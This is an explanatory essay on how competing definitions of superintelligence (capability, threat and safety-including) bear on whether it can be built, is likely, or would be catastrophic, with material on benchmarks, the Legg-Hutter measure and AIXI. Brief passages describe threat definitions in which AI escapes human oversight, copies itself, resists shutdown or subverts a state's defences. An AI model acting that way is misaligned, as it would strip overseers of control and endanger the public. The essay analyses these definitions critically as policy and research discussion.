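# How definitions of superintelligence bear on whether it can be built, is likely and would be catastrophic

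## What a definition can settle and what it cannot

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds humans in general mental ability. Most writers place it beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as able as a human across most mental tasks. The mathematician Irving J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and for decades the idea interested mainly philosophers and a few computer scientists. By 2026 researchers at large AI companies were mapping routes to superintelligence, and lawmakers in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban it. People now argue about whether it is coming and whether it would be a disaster, but they often mean different things by the word.

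Two definitions from 2026 show how much the meaning of "superintelligence" can vary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the word for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all fields of human activity. The definition includes nothing about weapons, governments or escape. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British law drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, applies the word to an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can disable, subvert or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft contains no test of general intelligence, so any system that can do this damage can qualify if it adapts its behaviour in ways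 its developers did not fully specify.

Three questions run through the arguments on this subject. Can anyone build a superintelligence? Will anyone build one? If someone did, would the result be a catastrophe? A "no" to the first settles the second, but a "yes" leaves it open, since people do not build everything they could. The question about catastrophe is conditional, so it can have an answer even if nobody ever builds the thing. (A machine that made free energy would transform the world economy. There will never be one.)

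Agreeing on a definition of superintelligence would not settle whether it can be built, is likely or would be catastrophic. In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked how the British government planned to regulate superintelligent AI. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that debate continues about its definition and about whether it is achievable (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A committee could end the first debate by agreeing on a wording, but it would know no more than before about whether superintelligence is achievable.

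### Describing a machine and having one

A definition of superintelligence is a test for deciding whether the word applies to a given machine. Whether any machine will ever pass that test is a separate question, and two old examples from physics show how different the answers can be.

A perpetual motion machine is a device that does work indefinitely without an outside source of energy. People can use that definition. An engineer who sees a wheel turning a pump day after day knows to look for a hidden battery. But no device will ever meet the definition, because doing work indefinitely without outside energy would break the law of conservation of energy. Inventors still apply for patents on such machines. Under *Section 4* of the UK patent office's manual, examiners treat the machines as having no industrial application because they clearly contradict well-established physical laws.

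When an invention rests on a theory that is merely doubtful, and the doubt about the facts is substantial, examiners ask whether the applicant's evidence gives a reasonable prospect that the theory would hold up at a trial with expert witnesses. If it does, the application goes forward. Both sorts of inventor may have described their machine equally clearly, so the examiner has to look past the description to the evidence.

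The other example ended better for the inventor. In 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction, more than four years before anyone knew that atoms of uranium could split. In the application text, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, Szilard described neutrons entering a material and freeing further neutrons, which free more in their turn. Szilard even calculated how thick the material would have to be. For a hollow sphere, with *s* the density of neutrons at distance *r* from the centre, the equation is

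D · d²(rs)/dr² + A · rs = 0, where D = aw/3 and A = w/(af).

Here *a* is the average distance a neutron travels between collisions, *w* is its average speed, and *f* is the average number of collisions needed to produce one new neutron. This implies a critical thickness, near which even a very weak source of neutrons can sustain a very strong reaction. The critical thickness is roughly proportional to a√(f/3).

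Whether the device could be built depended on *f*, which Szilard did not know for any element. If no material gives off new neutrons in this way, then *f* and the critical thickness are both infinite, and the application describes something nobody could assemble. Szilard suggested beryllium, based on a published measurement of its mass, and mentioned uranium and thorium as elements of the unstable kind the scheme required. Beryllium was a mistake, because knocking a neutron out of it uses up energy. A sensible physicist who read the application in 1934 could have dismissed it.

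In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium splits when neutrons strike it. In May 1939, *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* (Adler and von Halban, 1939) reported that each splitting frees enough neutrons to make a self-perpetuating chain seem possible. Enrico Fermi's team ran such a chain in Chicago in December 1942. The idea of a chain in which neutrons free more neutrons had been clear from the start, but it took an experiment to find how many neutrons each splitting frees.

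A clear definition of superintelligence does not settle whether it will be built. Neither Szilard's success nor the failure of perpetual motion is evidence either way. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) make the same point about their own terms. They separate AGI, superintelligence and "ultraintelligence" and complain that writers use the words interchangeably, but add that the distinctions are "insufficient to establish an inevitable technological trajectory".

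### Three grades of "possible"

Part of the trouble is the word "possible", which covers at least three different standards.

A thing is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction or, in the standard wording from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if it is consistent with the laws of logic. This condition is easy to meet, but a careless definition can still fail it. For example, a definition might require a machine to beat every possible opponent at chess, including exact copies of itself. We can rule out such a machine without an experiment, because when two copies play each other, at most one can win.

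A thing is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. A perpetual motion machine can be described without contradiction, but physics forbids it. Physics also forbids a computer that stores the best answer to every question of exactly a thousand characters. With an alphabet of thirty characters there are about 10^1477 such questions, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Genewein and colleagues state the general rule that finite space and energy cannot accommodate every logically possible arrangement of matter. But the shortage of atoms rules out only the stored table, not a machine that works out good answers as the questions arrive. To settle the matter, an argument that superintelligence is impossible would have to rule out every design, as conservation of energy does for perpetual motion machines.

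The last question is technical feasibility, which is whether people could achieve the thing with methods and resources they could have. The encyclopedia's entry *The Epistemology of Modality* draws a similar distinction between what is physically possible in theory and what is technologically possible. Making a gram of antimatter would break no law of nature, but physicists have made only billionths of a gram, and no known method could produce a gram at a price anyone could pay. Feasibility also depends on the date and the budget. Nuclear chain reactions were as physically possible in 1900 as in 1942, but nobody in 1900 had a way to make one. Someone who calls superintelligence feasible or infeasible should therefore give a time span and some idea of the cost.

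Anything people can build must be physically possible, and anything physically possible must be free of contradiction, but neither implication holds in reverse. Even if no law of nature makes human brains the most intelligent things possible, that does not show that superintelligence is only a matter of time, as a familiar argument claims. That forecast also requires that people be able to build it and choose to do so.

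Sceptics can make a similar jump if they infer from the limits on a superintelligence that it could not far surpass human organisations. Genewein and colleagues list several firm limits, including the speed of light, the energy that computing uses, and problems that no algorithm can solve. They also concede that it is hard to work out from these limits whether such a system could, say, cure ageing. One can consistently hold that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful but still far more capable than any human organisation.

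### What people put into the word

The definitions in circulation fall into three kinds.

A capability definition describes what a system can do compared with humans and leaves out harm. Google DeepMind's definition and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's much-quoted 2014 definition are both of this kind. A threat definition, such as the one in ControlAI's draft law, makes the power to cause great harm or escape control part of what "superintelligence" means. A safety-including definition restricts the word to systems that people control, that are helpful, or that stay within set limits.

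Anyone may define a word as they like, and a threat definition can be a reasonable choice. Lawmakers who want to ban a danger, for example, may prefer to name the danger. But it is a mistake to use the definition to reach a conclusion that needs a separate argument.

Anyone who asks "What will happen when superintelligence arrives?" assumes that it will arrive. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, though careful about trajectories, make a similar assumption when they say the crucial question is what will happen "when AGI becomes a reality". Putting existence into the definition does not establish it either. If superintelligence is defined as "an actual machine that outthinks all human experts" and there is no such machine, then nothing meets the definition, with or without the word "actual".

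A definition can also include the harm itself, or some property that leads towards it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal from the draft bill, defines superintelligence as AI systems that can by themselves compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability. On that definition, "a superintelligence can escape human oversight" is true by definition, just as "a widow has lost a spouse" is, so we can't learn from it whether any particular machine could escape. Instead of showing that superintelligence would be dangerous, one has to show that a given system, or one that somebody is likely to build, is a superintelligence in this sense.

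Some definitions make smaller additions that are easier to miss. The definition in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts with abilities above the human level in virtually all domains, then adds that the system "can potentially set its own goals". El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's "ultraintelligence" includes the capacity to improve its own architecture. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced ControlAI's bill in Parliament, went further in a speech to the House of Commons. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, he described superintelligent AI as an entity in its own right, able to improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Even the bill's own definition doesn't include self-improvement or self-copying. Perhaps very able systems would have all these properties, but that is a claim about how such machines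 would work, because being better than experts at every task does not by definition include wanting anything.

A definition that includes safety can likewise guarantee a reassuring conclusion. If only controllable systems count as superintelligence, then superintelligence will stay under control by definition, but an uncontrollable machine of equal ability would be just as dangerous under another name.

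The most slippery way is equivocation, which means using a word in one sense in one premise and in another sense in the next. Consider this argument:

1. AI companies will probably build superintelligence within ten years.
2. A superintelligence could overpower any government.
3. So AI companies will probably build something within ten years that could overpower any government.

A person might accept the first premise on a capability definition, after seeing AI's progress on expert work, and the second on a threat definition, which makes it nearly true by definition. The conclusion does not follow, because the two premises use the word in different senses. The argument also needs the premise that a system better than experts at virtually everything could overpower a government. That premise may well be true, but it is where most of the disagreement lies, and the double use of the word has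 hidden it. This mistake is more likely when a single text uses both senses, as *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, does by joining them with an "or".

In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence". He announced in the same speech that "super intelligence" would replace "artificial intelligence" in government documents, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) reports. In that usage the word covers all AI, including spam filters. Representative Greg Casar replied the next day that experts were warning superintelligence could kill countless people, and that Trump wanted to encourage it. The two surely disagree about AI policy, but their exchange alone does not show how much, because Trump was talking about an entire industry and Casar about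 a particular kind of machine.

### Four systems to try a definition on

Slogans about superintelligence tend to sound alike. The quickest way to find out what a definition covers is to try it on awkward cases, and four are enough.

- System A is superhuman in one field and useless outside it. Real examples exist: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.
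- System B is better than experts in many fields and yet poor at some tasks that most people find easy. It has an uneven ability profile, which researchers often call "jagged". Of the four it is the most like the leading AI models of 2026.
- System C answers questions better than any group of experts could, on any subject. It never acts, and it has no goals.
- System D is not broadly intelligent. It could not plan a holiday or explain a joke, but it can find its way into a country's military networks, adapt as the defenders respond, and leave the state unable to defend itself.

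Systems C and D separate being very clever from being very dangerous, which most pictures of superintelligence combine. The Google DeepMind definition, from Genewein and colleagues, would exclude D, as it does AlphaGo, because its superhuman ability is confined to one domain. But under ControlAI's draft, if the country in question is the United Kingdom, D is a superintelligence and anyone who deliberately set out to build it would be committing a crime.

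## Definitions that compare a machine with humans

A capability definition compares a machine with people at mental work. How demanding the definition is depends on which humans the machine has to beat, at which tasks, by how much, and with what time and tools on each side. Writers have been offering such definitions for sixty years, and nearly all of them have left the time and tools unspecified.

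### The wordings, from 1965 to 2026

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This test is severe because it allows no exceptions. A machine that outdid every physicist and novelist but lost to one crossword champion would fail. Good did not specify how long the person has to complete a task, or whether he may use a library.

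Good's definition does not include harm either. Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at perhaps a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but warned that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that a machine that met the definition could be a gain or a loss on that scale.

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity. It need not be conscious or wholly artificial, and Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) allows for a human brain with extra circuitry. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom argued that they are not intellects and that they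 do much worse than one person in many fields, since nobody can, for example, hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a shorter version of the definition, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes in a survey of definitions. In this version, a superintelligence is a mind whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The phrase "best human brains" has been replaced by "humans", which could mean typical people or the best in the world, though most readers seem to assume the best.

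*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a grid of performance and breadth. It measures performance against adults who have the skill in question. Level 2 starts at the 50th percentile, level 3 at the 90th and level 4 at the 99th, while a level 5 system "outperforms 100% of humans". Breadth is either narrow or general. The paper defines superintelligence as general AI at level 5, which outperforms every human at a broad range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It requires no minimum margin, so a system only slightly better than the best human at these tasks would qualify.

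Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of tasks a general system must pass. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people count as generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven. They also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI. They suggest that the useful comparison for a self-driving car may be with a driver who has modern safety aids.

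In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition would cover AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", wording that one signatory repeated in Asia Times. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), sets the lower bar of outperforming all humans at "most cognitive tasks". Some machines would therefore meet the press release's definition but not the statement's.

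Neither of the institute's wordings includes danger, but the actor Stephen Fry, who signed the statement, said that superintelligence would "by definition" result in a power that we could neither understand nor control. Being better at cognitive tasks does not imply this. The statement itself leaves open the possibility that superintelligence could be controlled, since the prohibition would end if there were strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably.

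In a report that Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and has since revised, Genewein and colleagues use the most demanding human comparison. They define superintelligence as a system that "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives" across "virtually all tasks and domains of human activity". They define AGI as a much weaker system, one that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Because current models are already superhuman in many respects, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks too.

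| Definition | Humans to beat | Range of tasks | Margin | Time and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best individual brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" | Not stated |
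| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Everyone who has the skill | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning | Any | Human use of tools left open |
| Future of Life Institute statement, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | Not stated |
| Press release by Hardin | All humans | Most cognitive tasks | Any | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks and domains | Reliably better, and about ten times faster | Ten years with 2010 technology for the humans |

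None of these definitions implies that anyone can build the machine. Almost none specify time or resources, and most describe the margin over humans only with an adverb such as "far", without saying how large it must be.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts numbers on the margin. Testers sort tasks into families and give them to the machine and to groups of experts under identical conditions. For each family, the margin is

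m = (q_A − q_H) / σ, where σ = s/√n.

Here q_A and q_H are the average scores of the machine and the experts, n is the number of tasks in the family, and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between their scores. The machine wins a family if m reaches some threshold, such as 2. A superintelligence must win every family and also meet conditions on self-improvement, coordination and physical embodiment, which most capability definitions leave out.

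m measures how sure the testers can be that the machine is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose the machine scores one point higher on average, and s is ten points. With 25 tasks, σ is 2 and m is 0.5, so the machine fails. With 400 similar tasks, σ is 0.5 and m is 2, so it passes. The machine's lead is one point in both cases, which is much less than Good meant by "far surpass".

### Faster, more numerous or better

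Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms that a superintelligence could take, which *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarises.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do ten years of thinking in about five minutes, and the outside world would seem to have almost stopped.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is especially good at work that its members can divide up and do in parallel, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. Under the EA Forum's entry, the whole must vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's companies and universities therefore do not qualify, and they do not qualify under Bostrom's 1998 definition either.

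A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the words of the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. People could not make up for this advantage by taking more time, just as a mouse with a century to think would not work out long division.

The difference between speed and quality shows why a definition should mention time. A copy of an ordinary person's mind that runs a million times faster would have more than a century to think during a one-hour exam, and it may well beat the best candidates in the room. If everyone can take as long as they like, most of its advantage disappears. Good's definition and both of Bostrom's allow either a timed or an untimed comparison, so it is unclear whether this machine meets them.

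### Ten years with the technology of 2010

People can do more with better tools, so any definition relative to humans sets a standard that rises as tools improve. Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the humans may use anything they can invent. The humans could then meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and giving it the task, so no machine could ever count as superintelligent.

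Their solution is to limit the humans to the technology and accumulated culture (textbooks, for instance) of 2010. The machine must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, a group roughly the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. It must also finish sooner, perhaps ten times sooner. The humans get credit for the best they could achieve under any arrangement, including leaving the job to their most talented member, so the machine can't win merely because working as a committee slows them down.

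The boom in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, began in 2012 with the image-recognition network AlexNet. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years from 2010 would not be enough for the experts to build a superintelligence first. History gives this judgment some support, since the world's AI researchers did not build anything close to one between 2010 and 2020.

This bar is high, because thirty thousand experts put in 300,000 years of work over the decade and the machine has about one year to do better. A single artificial mind of expert quality would have to run 300,000 times as fast as a person just to put in the same hours. Alternatively, 3,000 such minds could run at 100 times human speed. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, uses that speed in its "bare baseline" picture of one. Genewein and colleagues' definition allows for such a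 group, since a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

The drawback is that no one will run this contest. It would require 30,000 experts to work for ten years without anything invented since 2010, so for most tasks a judge would have to guess how well they would have done.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. In chess, computers could beat the best human well before human help stopped being useful. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, but for some years afterwards a strong player working with a computer could still beat a computer on its own. Good had expected something similar on a larger scale. He thought that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best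 intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines working closely together.

They set the obsolescence definition aside for two reasons. First, it may set a much higher bar, because people working with AI could still contribute something long after the AI alone had outperformed any group of people working without it. Second, it could wrongly suggest that humans would be obsolete. Even if they had no more thinking to contribute, humans would still be needed to direct the system towards results that humans find worthwhile.

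### Three systems under seven wordings

System A is superhuman in one field, system B beats experts in many fields but fails at some easy tasks, and system C answers any question better than any group of experts but never acts.

| Definition | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No | No | Probably |
| Bostrom, 1998 | No | Unclear | Probably |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No | Unclear | Yes |
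| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | No | Probably not | Yes, if it can learn new skills |
| Future of Life Institute statement, 2025 | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Press release by Hardin | No | Yes, if its strengths cover most tasks | Yes |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | No | No | Only if answering counts as doing |

System A is easy to classify. Morris and colleagues give AlphaFold their top level of performance, but they label it "Superhuman Narrow AI" and keep "superintelligence" for general systems.

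The definitions classify System B differently. Failing at one easy task is enough to fail Good's test. B might meet Bostrom's 1998 definition, which compares performance in whole fields, because a machine can excel at biology and still miscount the objects in a photograph. Under the press release's definition, the easiest to meet, B is a superintelligence if the fields in which it beats everyone make up more than half of cognitive tasks. In that case the institute wants to prohibit its development, even though B probably is not a superintelligence under the wording of the institute's own statement.

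Morris and colleagues offer two rules of thumb that support different answers here. Finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system falls short of a level. But a system that passes most of a broad benchmark at some level can be treated, for practical purposes, as having reached that level, because any failures still undiscovered would be too odd to matter. System B's failures are known and ordinary, so it probably shouldn't qualify.

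The grid also forces a choice between "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports this criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five grades of generality. One grade covers systems that operate successfully across most human cognitive domains, which seems about right for B.

System C passes most of the tests, because most of them concern thinking. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately, as something designers choose when they deploy a system. Bostrom's 1998 definition is a little harder for C to meet, since it is debatable whether a machine that only answers questions has social skills. The phrase "domains of human activity" is the hardest to apply, because people run hospitals and negotiate treaties, and C can only tell them how. Even though C's knowledge exceeds that of any research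 field, it qualifies under the DeepMind definition if a perfect set of instructions counts as doing the task, but not if the system must carry out the task itself from start to finish.

### Proofs and coffee mugs

The unevenness of system B has become extreme in the leading models of late 2026. AI has produced a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about which problems are hard for computers, and a machine-checked proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Genewein and colleagues cite work on both, along with a proof about the equations of fluid flow. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) points to a formalization of the generalized hypothesis in Lean,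 a program that checks proofs.

In these cases there is partial evidence of how the impossible contest would go. Mathematicians did not prove the Riemann hypothesis between 2010 and 2020, with technology at least as good as that of 2010, though tens of thousands of them never worked on it under a single plan. Even so, AI has arguably already cleared the DeepMind bar on a few problems.

*Humanity's First Exam* tests models on questions meant to be easy for people. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter in each word on a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions in May and June 2026, and kept a question only if at least one model in a panel of five got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be simple to explain, easy for people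 without special knowledge, and startling for a leading model to fail.

The finished exam has 544 questions in 20 categories. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues gave the exam to 18 models and scored them on single tries and on consistency, both across repeated runs and across a whole family.

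On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. With several tries, they succeeded at least once in every family. When they had to be right consistently, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal identifies the highest-scoring of these as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text and symbols.

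The exam's questions began as ones that some model had already failed, so the 14% failure rate doesn't show how often the best models fail easy everyday tasks. Requiring repeated success also lowers any imperfect score. Someone who is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. People make mistakes too, and a fair comparison would hold them to the same rule. The proofs and the exam results also don't describe a single machine, since some of the proofs came from unreleased models or very expensive runs.

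Even with those allowances, a system that can help to settle famous open problems but can't reliably count mugs is hard to classify. Its best work is far beyond "better than the best human", so changing the margin would make no difference. The classification depends on how tasks are divided under the phrase "virtually all tasks". If counting things in pictures is one minor task among thousands, a model could fail at it and still qualify. But counting objects, reading signs and following a line on a chart can also be separate tasks, and people do such things all day. Genewein and colleagues require a system that "reliably outperforms" its opponents. The results count against current models on reliability, because inconsistency accounts for nearly all of the best models' shortfall on this exam.

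### The objection that intelligence is not one scale

In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" because intelligence is not a single dimension. A gorilla, an octopus, a squirrel and a parrot cannot be ranked by intelligence, because each has its own mixture of abilities. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. On this view, machines will differ from us and be better at some things, without being more intelligent overall.

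People who worry about superintelligence often accept that intelligence has many dimensions and that people differ too much for there to be a single "human level". Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, for example, grants both points.

The comparison can still have meaning. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post replying to the essay, gives an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than the post's writer, because they are better at every one of these skills. Similarly, let M(t) be the machine's score on task t and H(t) the best human score. The machine dominates if M(t) > H(t) for every task t. This needs no common scale, because it compares scores only within a task and never adds a chess score to a poetry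 score.

Some definitions depend on a single scale of intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and identifying that human requires ranking everyone on one scale. The definitions in the tables mostly avoid this by comparing machines with humans task by task or field by field.

A commenter on the blog post reasonably asked whether we know which skills make up intelligence, as we largely do for playing centre field. Morris and colleagues leave the same question open when they ask what set of tasks a test of generality should contain.

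Kevin Kelly also predicts that no single entity will do everything better than we do. He argues that engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once and that a general tool loses to specialised ones, just as no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. He could be right, but the definitions only require a machine to outperform humans, and a general machine can lose to a chess program and still beat every human at chess. Only evidence can settle how much the trade-offs limit a general machine and whether a big enough one can overcome them.

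Genewein and colleagues discuss a more specific reason to expect a difference in kind, from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. People can process far more information than they can take in or pass on. Lawrence argues that this bottleneck forces us to build deep models of the world and of each other, and to think in abstractions. A computer can send and receive data so quickly that it may never need abstractions, and so may never learn to form them, or may form quite different ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to give models some grasp of human abstractions, though they are unsure whether it is enough. Under a capability definition, how a machine thinks matters only if it affects the results. If Lawrence is right, machines should keep failing at tasks that require the abstractions they lack.

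The objection does have force against system B. B does better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, so neither dominates, and the baseball argument doesn't settle the comparison. "Virtually all" allows for some tasks where B does worse, but someone then has to decide how finely to divide the tasks and how much each one counts. Genewein and colleagues keep their own definition informal and ground it in the Legg-Hutter measure, a formula that assigns a weight to every task a computer could in principle pose.

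## A mathematical definition that no machine can meet

The Legg-Hutter measure does not rely on comparison with humans. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expresses that definition as an equation. The equation gives every possible agent a score between 0 and 1. There is an agent with the highest score, but no computer program can be that agent.

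### Scoring an agent in every environment

An agent here is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards. The environment is whatever supplies the observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, keeping both coins if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

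The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, with total reward capped at 1. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to that environment.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A list of the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the list. Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition has to fix one, known as the reference machine.

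Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and the weights similarly give higher scores to agents that expect simple patterns.

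Suppose there were only three environments:

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent X's reward | Agent Y's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Third | 10 | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 |

X scores 0.9/4 + 0.5/16 + 0, or about 0.256. Y scores 0.6/4 + 0.9/16 + 1/1024, or about 0.207. X scores higher overall, even though Y does better in two of the three environments and X gets zero in the third. A perfect result in the third environment adds less than 0.001 to the total.

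The full measure also favours simple environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. System D, which can disable a state's defences but is not broadly intelligent, would also score very low. Any program that describes a particular country's military networks must be long, so the ability to break into them would add almost nothing to D's score.

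### The agent with the highest score

The top scorer is AIXI, an agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and it begins by giving simpler environments more probability, in line with the weights above. It then repeats four steps:

1. It considers every course of action and every way the environments might respond.
2. It works out the expected total reward of each course, averaged over the environments according to their probabilities.
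3. It takes the first action of the best course.
4. It observes the result, discards the environments that the result contradicts and adjusts the probabilities of the rest.

AIXI performs best on average across environments, but some other agent may beat it in any particular one. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player has settled on yes, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

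Nobody can write AIXI as a program, partly because K cannot be computed. To find the shortest program that prints a given string, one would have to run all the shorter candidates and see what they print. However long one waits, some may still be running, and no general method can tell which of them will ever stop, so one of them might still print the string later. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains that one can end the search after a fixed time and use the shortest program found so far, but this only approximates K.

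Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can choose AIXI's actions, even one that avoids calculating K, whatever the reference machine. If such a program existed, someone could build an environment that runs a copy of it to predict AIXI's next action. The environment would give no reward while the agent acts as predicted, and full reward forever once the agent does something else.

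This environment is computable, so AIXI must have given it some initial probability *w* greater than zero. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it actually takes, so as it keeps receiving zero reward, the reward it expects falls towards zero and eventually below *w*. But every observation has matched the environment perfectly, so the environment's probability is still at least *w*, and the expected reward for doing something else is also at least *w*. AIXI would therefore do something else, which contradicts the assumption that the program gives AIXI's choices.

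The idea of a computer that runs AIXI thus contradicts itself, although AIXI as a mathematical rule does not. This makes such a computer impossible in a stronger sense than a perpetual motion machine. The conclusion that no physical device could follow the rule also requires the assumption that a computer could simulate any physical process. Genewein and colleagues call this assumption a widely accepted conjecture, but note that the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed an exception.

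Some writers use "superintelligence" for AIXI. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) does so because AIXI maximises the Legg-Hutter score. Superintelligence in that sense is certainly impossible to build. Concluding that nobody can build a machine that outperforms every human expert would confuse two senses of the word, because the proof applies only to the perfect agent.

### What computable versions inherit

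Computable agents can get as close as one likes to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for a version of the measure in which rewards count for less the later they come. An agent that follows a table of AIXI's actions, covering everything that could happen in the first *k* steps, will score almost as well as AIXI if *k* is large enough, even if it behaves stupidly afterwards.

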